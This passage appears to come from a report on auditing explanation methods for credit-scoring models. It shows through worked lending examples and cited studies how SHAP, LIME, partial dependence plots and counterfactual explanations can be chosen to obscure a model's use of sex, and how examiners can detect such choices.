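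A narrow neighbourhood can also hide an input's effect. If a model's score jumps at an income of €30,000 and LIME samples only incomes between €18,000 and €22,000, its explanation will show that income has no effect. Rawal and colleagues point out that wide neighbourhoods contain more unrealistic cases, and that choosing the right width would require knowing in advance what the explanation should look like. An examiner can ask for LIME results at several widths and check whether any input appears at some widths but not others.

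Both methods also depend on how the provider prepares the inputs. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that SHAP's results change with ordinary steps such as transforming a continuous value or encoding a category differently. The examiner should ask for the list of inputs as the model receives them, and for any grouping the provider applied afterwards.

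### The refused woman compared with one person

With all 400 applicants as reference data, her sex got −0.05 and her contract −0.15. SHAP also works with a single reference case. Suppose the bank compares her with a man who works full-time and scores 0.6. Changing him into her one fact at a time gives:

| Order | Change due to sex | Change due to contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sex first | 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 | 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 |
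| Contract first | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 |
| Average | 0 | −0.2 |

If the bank compares her with a man who works part-time, who also scores 0.6, the result is reversed:

| Order | Change due to sex | Change due to contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sex first | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 |
| Contract first | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 |
| Average | −0.2 | 0 |

Both calculations are correct. One explains why she scored 0.2 less than a full-time man, and the other why she scored 0.2 less than a man with the same contract. The zero for sex in the comparison with the full-time man is the average of +0.2 and −0.2, so it does not mean that the model ignores sex. An examiner who asks for the change in each order as well as the average can tell whether opposite effects cancelled out or sex had no effect.

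When she is compared with a full-time woman, her sex gets 0 and her contract gets −0.4. When she is compared with another part-time woman, both get 0. The average of the four comparisons is −0.05 for sex and −0.15 for contract, which is the result for all 400 applicants. That result therefore combines four comparisons, most of which nobody who suspects discrimination would make.

Some references suit some purposes better than others. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) recommends comparing a candidate with the advantaged group instead of the average candidate, because a bias audit is meant to find out whether the decision would differ for a member of that group. The refused woman would then be compared with the part-time man. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests that a refused loan applicant may be better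 served by a reference that shares everything the applicant cannot change. She would then be compared with the full-time woman, which gives sex an attribution of 0 however the model uses it. A bank could follow that advice out of concern for its applicants and never report an effect of sex.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a provider can influence explanations in ways that nobody can detect. SHAP allows at least one check on the choice of reference data, because the attributions add up to the applicant's score minus the average score of that data. If the bank's attributions for a woman who scored 0.4 add up to −0.4, the reference data must average 0.8, and only full-time women score that much. Often, though, the sum doesn't identify the reference data. Full-time men, part-time men and the whole population all average 0.6, so the sum is −0.2 for all three.

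### Comparison groups in credit scoring

Lenders seldom use a single reference case, but the choice between reference groups has similar effects. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with two groups of 50 applicants who had narrowly passed, one chosen at random and the other made up of those the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant. Switching between the groups changed the main reason for refusal for 32% of applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7%.

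One applicant had a recent serious payment default and was using 53% of the available credit. Against the random group, the default contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76 in log-odds, and credit use contributed −0.07. Against the similar group, credit use contributed 1.14 and the default 0.61, because everyone in that group had missed payments too. The total gap was almost the same, at 1.75, so adding up the attributions would not have revealed the switch. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change was unusually large, and the 32% comes from simulated records. Still, a lender could argue that both groups fit the official American interpretation's comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, so the interpretation may not settle which reason should come first.

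A stronger objection to using different references for different people is that attributions for two groups are comparable only if they share the same reference, as *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) states. If the bank compares women only with women and men only with men, the lending model's attribution for sex is 0 for all 400 applicants. It would still be 0 if the bank refused every woman. An examiner should reject such attributions as evidence about how the model uses sex, though they may be reasonable for telling each applicant what to improve.

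### Versions of the Shapley value

Providers often defend SHAP by saying that the Shapley value is the only method with certain desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi accept the theorem but argue that this use of it is mistaken. The theorem applies once somebody has decided what the model returns when some facts are missing, and there are many ways to decide that. They study three:

- The baseline version takes the missing facts from one chosen reference case.
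- The random-baseline version averages the baseline results over many reference cases.
- The conditional version averages the model's outputs over cases that share the known facts.

The conditional version can credit an input that the model never uses. In the altered population, 160 of the 200 women and 40 of the 200 men work part-time. One new model gives full-time workers 0.8 and part-time workers 0.4, regardless of sex. A second new model gives men 0.8 and women 0.4, regardless of contract. Both give a part-time woman 0.4.

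| | Random-baseline: sex | Random-baseline: contract | Conditional: sex | Conditional: contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses only contract | 0 | −0.2 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| Model that uses only sex | −0.2 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.06 |

For the model that uses only sex, the conditional version attributes almost a third of the effect to contract. With more inputs related to sex, it could spread the effect further, and sex might drop out of the top reasons. Sundararajan and Najmi note that the same property can harm an honest provider by making a model that ignores sex appear to use it. In their test on data from 442 diabetes patients, the model used only three of ten inputs, but the conditional version also gave weight to the other seven.

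They also found a weakness in data with many distinct values. If none of an applicant's values occurs elsewhere in the data, the conditional version divides the whole difference equally among the inputs, whatever the model does. Treating nearby values as equal avoids this, but the results then depend on what counts as nearby, which is another setting the provider can choose.

To find out whether a model uses sex, an examiner should ask for the baseline or random-baseline version. Both always give 0 to an unused input, so a non-zero value shows that the model uses it. A value of 0 does not show that the input is unused, since the comparison with the full-time man gave 0 for sex even though the model uses it. Both versions also share a weakness with partial dependence plots, because they can combine facts that never occur together.

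Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the baseline version is the only one that satisfies a longer list of properties. Their proof strengthens the case for that version but doesn't establish which baseline to use, and they accept that sometimes no choice is compelling.

### Averages over many applicants

Providers also summarise attributions over many cases to describe the whole model. Using all 400 applicants as reference data, the lending model gives:

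| Applicants | Sex | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Men, full-time | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Men, part-time | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Women, full-time | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Women, part-time | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Signed average | 0 | 0 |
| Average size, ignoring the sign | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The signed average is useless here because it is zero even for contract, which clearly matters. Whenever the inputs are unrelated and the provider averages over the same people it used as reference data, the signed average is zero for every input in every model. Under these conditions, a bank could truthfully report that the average attribution of sex is zero even if its model relied heavily on sex.

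The examiner should ask for the average size of the attributions to sex, which shows that the model uses sex. Changing an applicant's sex moves every score by 0.2, but the average understates this effect because half of the reference cases already have the applicant's sex and SHAP splits the interaction between sex and contract equally between the two features.

Average size also hides the direction of an effect and dilutes effects on small groups. An input that lowers the scores of 2% of applicants by 0.3 and doesn't affect the rest has an average size of 0.006, and would probably appear near the bottom of any chart. The examiner should also request separate signed averages for refused and approved applicants within each relevant group. In the lending model, the refused applicants are all part-time women, and their signed average for sex is −0.05.

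### Too few reference cases

Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP with 100 reference cases per run, a number common in SHAP's official tutorials. On a dataset of 45,000 credit records, two runs for the same person and the same neural network gave different leading inputs 42.9% of the time. On two smaller datasets, the usual leading input came first in about 96–97% of runs. An examiner can't tell whether 100 cases are enough without seeing repeated runs on the provider's own model.

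Computing time can be an obstacle. One run for 9,000 people took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. An examiner would need only a few runs for a few dozen refused applicants to see whether the main reasons are stable.

A provider may try to solve the problem by using K-Means clustering to condense the reference data into a few typical cases. Hwang and colleagues found that this made the results much more consistent, but that they often differed systematically from those for the full data. For a decision tree on the same credit records, the top three inputs differed from the full-data result by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. The results from condensed data are not necessarily wrong, but they are relative to a different reference population, which may not be the one the provider intended.

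### Whether quality measures can expose a convenient attribution

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a credit refusal notice meant to discourage discrimination must give the real grounds for the decision. Otherwise a creditor could give a harmless reason when the actual one was a protected characteristic. If there were a reliable measure of whether an attribution reflects the real grounds, an examiner could compare the scores of the provider's attribution and its alternatives.

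*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value on five datasets, and no version was best on every measure. One version filled in missing facts using only cases with a particular model output, as a lender might use only approved applicants. It came first on three measures, but the people who used it were less likely than average to call it clear. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, no version reliably improved accuracy, although several made reviewers more confident. A provider could therefore pick a measure that favours its preferred version, and its own analysts' approval would be weak evidence for that choice.

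Some measures are also circular. A common one alters the inputs an explanation marks as important and records how much the output changes. Rawal and colleagues show that if such a measure alters cases in the same way LIME does, LIME will do well on it almost by definition.

The AXE measure uses only real cases. For each person, it takes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and finds the other people most similar on those inputs alone. It then checks whether the model's outputs for these neighbours predict its output for that person. The score is the share of people for whom the prediction is right. An examiner needs only the cases, the model's outputs and the explanations, and doesn't have to run the model.

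*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* tests AXE on models that make nearly the same predictions (a Rashomon set). Its ten models, trained on German credit data and two criminal justice datasets, used only a protected input, sex or race, to make decisions about real people. They had been altered so that SHAP or LIME would attribute those decisions to an irrelevant input. In the test, a good measure should score explanations that name the protected input higher than explanations that name the irrelevant one.

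| Measure | What it checks | Models on which it failed |
|---|---|---|
| AXE | whether the top input predicts the output among real cases | 0 of 10 |
| PGI | how much the output moves when the top input changes | 3 of 10 |
| PGU | how little the output moves when the other inputs change | 7 of 10 |

Correct explanations scored between 0.955 and 1 on AXE, while misleading ones scored between 0.68 and 0.765. This wide gap makes AXE a sensible test for an examiner who suspects this kind of tampering.

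These results are much weaker evidence about a provider that merely chose a convenient attribution. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, each with a single important input, whereas SHAP and LIME spread weight over many inputs. Every model relied entirely on the protected input, so that input was bound to predict the output almost perfectly. All the misleading explanations also named inputs that played no part in the decisions about real people, but a provider choosing among correct attributions would be more likely to name an input that did.

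The lending model is a case of this kind, and AXE can't distinguish between its explanations. If an explanation of the woman's refusal ranks contract first, her neighbours are the part-time workers, and if it ranks sex first, they are the women. The bank refused half of each group, so AXE's prediction is a random guess either way. If AXE uses the top two inputs, both explanations contain the same two and get the same perfect score. In the altered population, where most women work part-time, either input alone predicts her refusal correctly, and both score 90% over all 400 applicants.

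Small differences in AXE scores can also mean little. Rawal and colleagues scored four conflicting explanations of one diabetes prediction using five neighbours. SHAP got 1.0 and another method got 0.8, a difference of one neighbour.

### How far defaults and stability checks narrow the choice

A provider might reply that this freedom is mostly theoretical, because it used the software's default settings and got the same result each time it repeated the calculation. *RelShap* (2026) supports part of this reply. It says that the choice of reference data makes a negligible difference as long as the data resemble the model's training data, and that problems come from heavily skewed reference data.

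The reply is partly convincing. Fixed defaults make it harder for a provider to adjust LIME's kernel width until an input it wants to hide disappears from the explanation, and repeated runs expose a provider that reran SHAP until it got the result it wanted. If the reference data are a large random sample of all applicants, the provider's choice of sample should make little difference.

But a default number of reference cases doesn't determine which cases are used. A provider can deliberately skew the reference data by comparing a refused applicant with approved applicants, with similar people or with people of the same sex, and there are reasonable arguments for each choice. Stability checks don't help, because each of these comparisons can give stable results. The bank could compare the refused woman with the full-time man a thousand times and always get an attribution of 0 for sex.

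Defaults and stability checks therefore keep a provider from exploiting most of the variation due to chance, but leave it largely free to choose whom an applicant is compared with. An examiner can test the effect of that choice by naming two or three reference groups and asking for the same applicant's attributions against each. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, which had six groups of inputs, an exact calculation took 64 runs of the model per reference case, or 3,200 for a reference group of 50. If the leading reason stays the same, the provider's choice of reference group mattered little for that applicant. If sex or race appears only in the comparisons that the provider did not use, the provider should have to explain its choice.

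## Detecting a change of method in accounts of the whole model

Suppose the bank in the lending example has to describe its model in an annual report. It trains a surrogate tree and sees that the tree predicts refusal only for women who work part-time. It publishes the partial dependence plot for sex instead, which is flat because opposite effects cancel out. Goethals and colleagues give a switch of this kind as their first example of how a provider can exploit the choice of method. An examiner can detect the switch, but needs more than the report to do so.

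### Why the switch is hard to notice

Refused applicants can compare their letters, but a regulator receives only one report on the whole model and has nothing to compare it with. The partial dependence plot in that report also looks ordinary. *XAI-Arena* (2026) lists such plots among the methods common in practice, and Goethals and colleagues name them as typical global explanations, along with rule extraction, the family that includes surrogate trees.

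If the bank never shared the tree, the regulator doesn't know there was anything to compare. Hinns and colleagues, writing about counterfactual explanations, conclude that an examiner who sees only the reported explanations can rarely verify them. A regulator who has only one plot is in much the same position.

Banks also have honest reasons to replace a tree with plots. Plots are easier to read, new software may produce them automatically, and a small tree may no longer match a model that has grown more complex. An examiner can test the last reason by measuring the tree's fidelity. In the lending example it is still 100%, so a bank that gave this reason would be wrong.

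### Two methods on two versions of the model

The switch is easier to catch if the provider has published the tree before. Suppose last year's report contained the tree, and this year's contains the plot and a statement that sex no longer matters. The bank may have repaired the model or only changed the method. The examiner runs both methods on both versions of the model to find out which.

| | Last year's model | This year's model, if unchanged | This year's model, if everyone now scores 0.6 |
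|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tree | refuses women who work part-time | refuses women who work part-time | approves everyone |
| Plot for sex | flat at 0.6 | flat at 0.6 | flat at 0.6 |

The plot is the same in every column. It would have been flat last year too, so it can't support a claim that anything has changed since. Only the tree differs between the last two columns, so readers need it to distinguish a repair from a change of method.

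All the runs should use the same applicants and settings. The plot depends on how many applicants work part-time, and lowering a tree's size limit can remove its question about sex. If the bank's applicants have changed a lot in a year, the examiner can repeat the comparison with each year's applicants.

A plot for contract would have revealed this repair, because its drop from 0.7 to 0.5 would have disappeared. But suppose the bank had instead repaired the model by giving every full-time worker 0.7 and every part-time worker 0.5. The new model would ignore sex and approve everyone, yet both of its plots would be identical to last year's. A bank that had repaired its model this way could not prove it with the plots, so it would have good reason to supply the tree.

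If the provider no longer has last year's model, the examiner can still compare last year's published tree with a new tree made by applying the old method to this year's model. That run is the most informative of the four, so if the provider agrees to only one extra run, it should be this one.

The tree also has weaknesses, because it imitates the bank's decisions and not its scores. If the bank lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, it would approve everyone and the tree would no longer include sex, even though the scores would not change. That matters if the bank also uses the scores to set interest rates, so the examiner should also ask for a tree that imitates the scores.

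The plot can also change while the decisions stay the same. If the bank raised the score of part-time women from 0.4 to 0.45, the plot for sex would change from flat to a slight advantage for women (0.625 against 0.6). The bank would still refuse the same 100 women, and the tree of decisions would not change.

Without an earlier report, the examiner can still run both methods on the current model. If the plot is flat but the tree splits on sex, the report left out something important. This doesn't show that the bank had seen such a tree, which is one reason to make providers register their method in advance.

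### Finding the cases where the versions disagree

Comparing two trees by eye works when each has two splits. With larger trees, small changes in the model can rearrange many of the questions, and it becomes hard to say what has changed. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, propose explaining the difference between the versions directly. Their method has four steps:

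1. Pool the data used to train the two versions.
2. Run every case through both and label it according to whether the decisions agree.
3. Train a decision tree to predict these labels.
4. Keep the branches that predict disagreement, and write each one as a rule.

The method needs only the cases and the two versions' decisions on them, not access to the inside of either model. If the bank has really repaired the lending model, the method produces a single rule, "women who work part-time", covering 100 of the 400 applicants. If the bank has left the model unchanged, the two versions never disagree, so the method produces no rules.

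The rules are less reliable on real data. Rida and colleagues altered part of the ELEC2 dataset in different ways and retrained models on it. When each rule had to cover at least 1% of the training cases, about seven or eight rules caught 82% of the disagreements after a large shift in the data, but two rules caught only 25% after slight random noise. When each rule had to cover at least 10%, the method found no rules for the slight changes.

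A provider could therefore run this comparison with a coarse setting and truthfully report that it found no rule. The examiner should first ask how many decisions changed, in total and for each group, since these counts don't depend on any setting. *VERBA* (2025) uses a language model to describe how two models differ. Its descriptions may be easier to read, but the examiner would need to check them against the same counts.

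### Comparing the global account with local explanations

Many providers that publish a global account also explain individual decisions. If the two kinds of explanation describe the same model, an examiner can use one to test the other.

The test can be exact for partial dependence plots and SHAP. If a model has no interactions, an applicant's SHAP value for an input equals the height of that input's plot at the applicant's value minus the plot's average height over all applicants. This assumes the random-baseline version of SHAP and the same applicants for both methods. The examiner can therefore calculate the expected SHAP values from the plots.

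| | Average size expected from the plot | Average size of the SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0 | 0.05 |
| Contract | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The row for sex shows that the flat plot has left something out. Signed averages would have hidden this, because they are zero for both inputs. The figures in the row for contract agree only by accident. The plot implies an attribution of 0.10 in size for every applicant, while the actual sizes are 0.05 for men and 0.15 for women. Comparing applicant by applicant, or at least group by group, is safer than relying on the average.

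A mismatch shows the examiner which input to ask about, but it is not in itself evidence of deceit. Besides interactions, *XALIGN* lists sparse data and erratic model behaviour as possible causes.

A provider that doesn't explain individual decisions can still supply a second global measure. Herbinger and colleagues compare how much of the variance in a model's output an input explains alone with how much it explains when its interactions are included. In the lending model, sex alone explains none of the variance in the scores, but its interaction with contract accounts for half. Ranking inputs by what each explains alone would put sex last, so the examiner should ask for both measures.

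*XALIGN* treats agreement between the accounts as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, which is reasonable for developers who want to understand their own model. But *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that agreement between two methods cannot establish that either is faithful to the model. For example, SHAP values that compare women only with women and men only with men would match the flat plot for sex, and neither would reveal that the model uses sex.

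The check also assumes that the local explanations are real. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) examines whether an auditor, or a group of users who pool their decisions and explanations, could confirm this by checking them for consistency. This can take an impractical number of queries when a model has many inputs. It is more difficult when each explanation holds only for a small region around one applicant, because other applicants will rarely fall inside that region and there is little to check the explanation against. An examiner who can run the model should therefore calculate the attributions instead of collecting them from letters.

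### Counting decisions by group

The most direct check is to compare the refusal rates for men and women in the two years, which doesn't require an explanation method. In the lending model, the bank refuses none of the men and half of the women. If it has repaired the model, it refuses nobody. An examiner can therefore see from the rates whether the refusals have stopped, whatever the report contains.

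To isolate the effect of sex, the examiner can instead change only an applicant's sex and see whether the decision changes. In the lending model, it changes for every part-time worker and for no full-time worker. This test requires running the model, whereas the examiner can calculate refusal rates from decisions the bank has already made.

### Whether the explanation is then redundant

Bordt and colleagues argue that examiners should ignore the provider's explanation and test the model's decisions for discrimination directly. An examiner has to be able to run cases through the model even to check whether the explanation relates to it at all, and an examiner who can do that can already test the decisions. The provider also had no reason to choose an explanation that would reveal discrimination. They think the same holds when the examiner has the source code and the training data, because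 there is still no correct explanation to compare the provider's with.

The argument is right that an examiner who spends a month on the bank's plots before looking at its refusal rates has wasted most of that month. It is also right that a clean explanation from the provider is poor evidence of a fair model. But it applies less well to the comparison of two methods on two versions of a model. Bordt and colleagues are mainly concerned with local explanations, and they accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods. They care that the examiner designs and runs the tests, as the examiner does in this comparison. They also leave open how much an examiner can establish just by running cases through a model.

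An examiner may not know which combinations of inputs to count. In the lending model, the bank refuses every woman who works part-time and nobody else. Refusal rates differ by contract exactly as much as by sex, and neither comparison reveals this rule. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 190 pairs to examine and many more combinations of three. The examiner can use a tree to find likely combinations, then confirm them by counting.

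Explanations can also reduce the number of cases an examiner has to run. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) measured how many cases are needed to discover that a model uses a particular input. The models were decision trees, and the provider returned each decision with the path of questions that led to it.

| Data and input | Depth of the tree | Average runs with explanations | Average runs with random testing |
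|---|---|---|---|
| US census, sex | 9 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit default, sex | 9 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex | 15 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 15 | 2 | 9 |

For a model that is a simple weighted sum, they prove that one counterfactual explanation is enough. The closest case with the other decision differs from the original in every input that the model uses. (This depends on measuring closeness as straight-line distance over all inputs. A short letter like Bob's, which changes as few inputs as possible, would not do.)

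These savings matter little to an examiner who has the model on a computer and can run 900 cases in a second, but they matter more to one who has to submit test applications through a bank's website. The second examiner is also the least able to check whether the explanations are true, and Yadav and colleagues assume a truthful provider. They concede that where lying is likely, testing without explanations can be better than verifying them first. For one type of explanation, detecting an effect on 1% of cases takes on the order of 100 direct tests, whereas verifying the explanation to the same precision takes on the order of 10,000 runs. Bordt and colleagues are therefore right about efficiency in the cases that concern them, where the provider may lie.

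The choice of explanation matters a great deal for regulators that can't examine the whole model. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, simulated a lender that predicts default from more than 500 inputs, and a regulator that sees only a simple description based on a few of them. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. When the regulator set limits on a description of the model's average behaviour, the gap fell to 0.9 points. When the description focused instead on the inputs most related to differences between the groups, the gap was close to zero. Forcing the lender to use a very simple model reduced the gap by only 1 point and made its predictions considerably worse.

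Most of the improvement came from having any description at all, but the targeted description did best. Because the regulator decides what the description covers in this simulation, the result supports letting the examiner choose the method. It gives no reason to trust a method that the provider chose.

Finally, refusal rates show how a model treats people, but not whether the provider hid that treatment. An examiner may need to establish both, especially under Regulation B, which no longer has an effects test. If last year's report contained a tree that split on sex, this year's contains only a flat plot, and a new tree still splits on sex, then the bank had the information and stopped reporting it, so it can't claim ignorance, though it may have been careless.

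### When the model changes and the method does not

A provider can also keep its method and replace the model. To an outside observer, this can look much like a change of method, because the explanation changes while most of the decisions stay the same.

Suppose that in the altered population, where most part-time workers are women, the bank replaces the lending model with the one that uses only contract type (0.8 for full-time and 0.4 for part-time workers).

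| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tree | refuses women who work part-time | refuses everyone who works part-time |
| Plot for sex | flat at 0.6 | flat at 0.6 |
| Women refused | 80% | 80% |
| Men refused | 0% | 20% |

Sex no longer appears in the tree, and this time the bank has actually stopped using it. But the bank would still refuse every woman it refused last year. The gap between the sexes has narrowed from 80 points to 60 only because the bank now refuses 40 men as well. Whether this is a repair depends on whether the law governs how the bank decides or who gets a loan. An examiner who ran only the two methods on the two versions would report a repair and would not notice that the change had helped no applicants.

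With real models, even the change in the explanation can be hard to interpret. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) define the term as searching among models of similar accuracy for one with a convenient explanation. On 23 datasets, they took the input that SHAP ranked first for a standard model and checked whether it stayed in the top three for more accurate models. In about a third of the datasets, it stayed in the top three for every more accurate model they found. In a similar share, it dropped out for almost every one. They present no evidence that anyone has X-hacked in practice.

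If a bank upgrades its model and sex drops out of the top three inputs, an examiner cannot tell from the ranking alone whether the bank searched for that result or almost any upgrade would have produced it. The examiner can check whether the new model is more accurate, as the bank presumably says, and whether the decisions about women changed along with the ranking. If the accuracy and the decisions are nearly the same as before and only the explanation has improved, the bank should have to explain why it replaced the model.

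## Detecting a change of method across explanations to individuals

A regulator may see only one explanation of a whole model, but a bank that refuses 5,000 applicants sends each of them a letter. If the bank explains most refusals with one method and a few awkward ones with another, anybody who compares the letters might notice. Goethals and colleagues therefore expect changing the method to be riskier for the provider here than changing a method's settings or rerunning it. They write that the change "may attract greater attention", because a chart of scores looks very different from a sentence.

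### Who would notice

The argument is plausible, but Goethals and colleagues did not test it, and it assumes that somebody sees both formats. In the lending example, normally only the bank has all the letters. The woman who was refused a loan gets one, and if it contains a counterfactual explanation, she can't know that the bank sent other people a list of attributions.

The format of an explanation can also hide which method produced it. American lenders send refused applicants a short list of principal reasons. A lender could draw up that list from SHAP values, LIME or the inputs that a counterfactual explanation changes, and the letters would look alike whichever it used. An examiner who finds letters in different formats has good evidence that the lender used more than one method, but can't conclude from a uniform format that it used only one.

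### Different algorithms, the same kind of sentence

The table by Goethals and colleagues mentioned earlier shows how much an explanation can change for one refused applicant in the Australian credit data while the format stays the same. Eight of the algorithms found a counterfactual explanation, and a ninth, GeCo, found none.

| Algorithm | Inputs changed | Which inputs |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 1 | other investments |
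| SEDC | 1 | bank account |
| CBR | 2 | residence time, bank account |
| NICE (sparse) | 4 | residence time, job status, employment time, savings |
| NICE (proximity) | 5 | the same four and age |
| NICE (plausibility) | 7 | age, residence time, home status, occupation, employment time, housing expense, savings |
| NICE (none) | 8 | the same seven and job status |
| WIT | 14 | all of them, including sex |

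A bank could put any of the eight explanations in a letter that begins "You would have received credit if", and the applicant couldn't tell which algorithm had produced it. Two applicants who compared letters would probably attribute the differences to their own circumstances.

Seven of the eight explanations leave out sex, so a provider that wanted to avoid the subject could choose any of them. The eighth, from WIT, includes sex but does not show that the model discriminates. WIT returns the closest real applicant who got the other decision, and that person happened to be of the other sex. The other seven show that the decision could change while the applicant's sex stayed the same.

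Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how much freedom the choice of explanation method gives a provider. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 datasets and explained 200 predictions per model with 12 methods, producing 192,000 explanations. Ten of the methods were counterfactual. The other two were SHAP, for which they counted the top seven inputs, and Anchors, which gives an if-then rule that holds for similar cases. For each person, they calculated what share of the inputs a provider could leave out of the explanation by choosing a suitable method, and what share it could include.

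| Methods the provider can choose from | Inputs it can leave out | Inputs it can bring in |
|---|---|---|
| The four counterfactual methods that only try to keep changes small | 97–98% | 36–37% |
| All ten counterfactual methods | 99.6% | 62–63% |
| All ten, SHAP and Anchors | 99.8–99.9% | 73–74% |

The figures for leaving inputs out are high largely because a single explanation names few inputs. The sparse version of NICE changes only about 15% of the inputs on average, so a provider that used nothing else would already leave out about 85%, many of which may hardly matter to the model. The provider can also leave out nearly all of the other 15% by switching to another algorithm. With all ten methods to choose from, the figure was 100% on the Australian and German credit data, meaning that the provider could keep any input out of anyone's explanation.

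Bringing a particular input into the explanation is harder. The share ranged from about 20% to 100% depending on the dataset, but was almost the same for random forests and neural networks.

An examiner may be able to detect a change of method by counting the inputs that each counterfactual changes. In the same measurements, GeCo changed an average of 74% of the inputs for the neural networks, and the sparse version of NICE changed 14%. For a model with 20 inputs, that is about 15 changes against three. If most of a bank's counterfactual letters mention three changes and a few mention 15, the bank has probably used two algorithms or two settings. Counting would not separate DiCE, SEDC and the plausibility version of NICE, which all changed between 30% and 32% of the inputs.

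The suggested values can also reveal the algorithm. One version of NICE returns a real applicant, as WIT does. In the Australian table, every new value in the other three versions matches that applicant's, and all four versions change savings from 125 to 136. An examiner with the training data could look for such matches. Other algorithms produce combinations that no real person has. For one woman in the US census data, SEDC's explanation described a never-married man whose family role was "wife".

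### What a pool of letters can show

A consumer organisation, law firm or regulator can collect letters from many recipients. If a bank uses a second method for 5% of its letters, the chance that a random sample of n letters includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

For 10 letters the chance is 40%, and for 60 letters it is 95%. So a modest collection is enough to discover that a second method exists, if its results look different from those of the first.

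The calculation assumes that the letters are a random sample, but letters that people volunteer rarely are. If the bank used the second method only for women who work part-time, and none of them came forward, collecting 600 letters instead of 10 would not help the examiner detect it. The examiner can improve the odds by collecting letters from the group most likely to be affected. Suppose the 5% of recipients who get the second method all belong to a group that makes up a fifth of recipients. A quarter of that group then gets the second method, and 10 random letters from the group have a 94% chance of including at least one that uses it.

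Finding two methods is only the beginning, because the provider may use them equally often for everyone. Suppose the examiner has letters from 100 refused men and 100 refused women, and that 90 of the men but only 60 of the women received a counterfactual explanation. The usual test divides the difference between the two shares by the amount of variation that chance would produce if the bank treated both groups alike:

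z = (0.90 − 0.60) / √(0.75 × 0.25 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 4.9.

The 0.75 is the share of all 200 people who received a counterfactual explanation, and 0.25 is the share who did not. Chance alone produces a z beyond 2 in either direction about once in 20 comparisons, and one beyond 4.9 about once in a million. With 10 men and 10 women and the same shares (nine and six), z would be 1.5, which is too small to rule out chance. An examiner therefore needs far more letters to show that a bank uses two methods unevenly than to show that it uses two methods at all.

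An examiner who compares many groups should expect a few z values beyond 2 by chance. One z of 2.1 in twenty comparisons could easily be chance, but a z of 4.9 would be unlikely to arise that way even in thousands of comparisons.

The test works even when all the letters have the same format. The examiner can count the letters whose explanations change more than five inputs, or those that mention working hours, and compare the groups in the same way. If the bank uses one method and picks among its results, differences in these counts may be the only evidence of this in the letters.

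### Innocent reasons for a difference

With a z of 4.9, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test doesn't show why the bank treated the groups differently. The most ordinary reason is that a method sometimes fails to find an explanation, as GeCo did for the Australian applicant and CBR did for the woman in the census data. A bank that must send every refused applicant a reason needs a second method for such cases, and Brughmans and colleagues list this fallback among the benefits of having several methods.

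The counterfactual search can fail more often for one group than another, even if the bank applies the same rule to everybody. Suppose the bank sends attributions whenever the search fails. The search might always succeed for applicants who narrowly missed the passing score, but only half the time for those who missed it by a lot.

| Received a counterfactual explanation | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
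| Narrow refusals | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 |
| Wide refusals | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
| All refusals | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The totals are the same ones that gave a z of 4.9, yet within each row the bank treats men and women identically. To draw up this table from letters that don't state the score, the examiner would need the bank to supply the scores. The table would show that the bank didn't choose the method by sex. It would also raise the question of why four-fifths of the refused women missed the passing score by a lot, when only a fifth of the refused men did.

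If a bank's letters gave only attributions before March and only counterfactual explanations from March on, the bank probably changed its software. Men and women may then have received different kinds of explanation only because more women applied early in the year. A bank may also use explanation tools from different suppliers for credit cards and mortgages. The examiner should therefore compare letters about the same product from the same months before comparing men with women.

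When a bank says it uses a second explanation method as a fallback, the examiner still needs to ask what triggers it. The bank has a technical reason to switch if the first method's search found nothing, but it is selecting by content if it switches because the search found something it doesn't want to send. The examiner can tell which by running the first method for the people who received the second and seeing what it returns.

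A provider can also select by content with good intentions. A bank might decide never to tell people that they would have got the loan if they were 20 years younger, because they can't act on it, and send them attributions instead. If older applicants then received far more attributions than younger ones, this would suggest that age matters to the model, whatever the bank's motive. The examiner should check whether the attributions name age. The bank has hidden nothing if they do, but otherwise its rule has removed age from the letters altogether.

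### Facebook's explanations of advertisements

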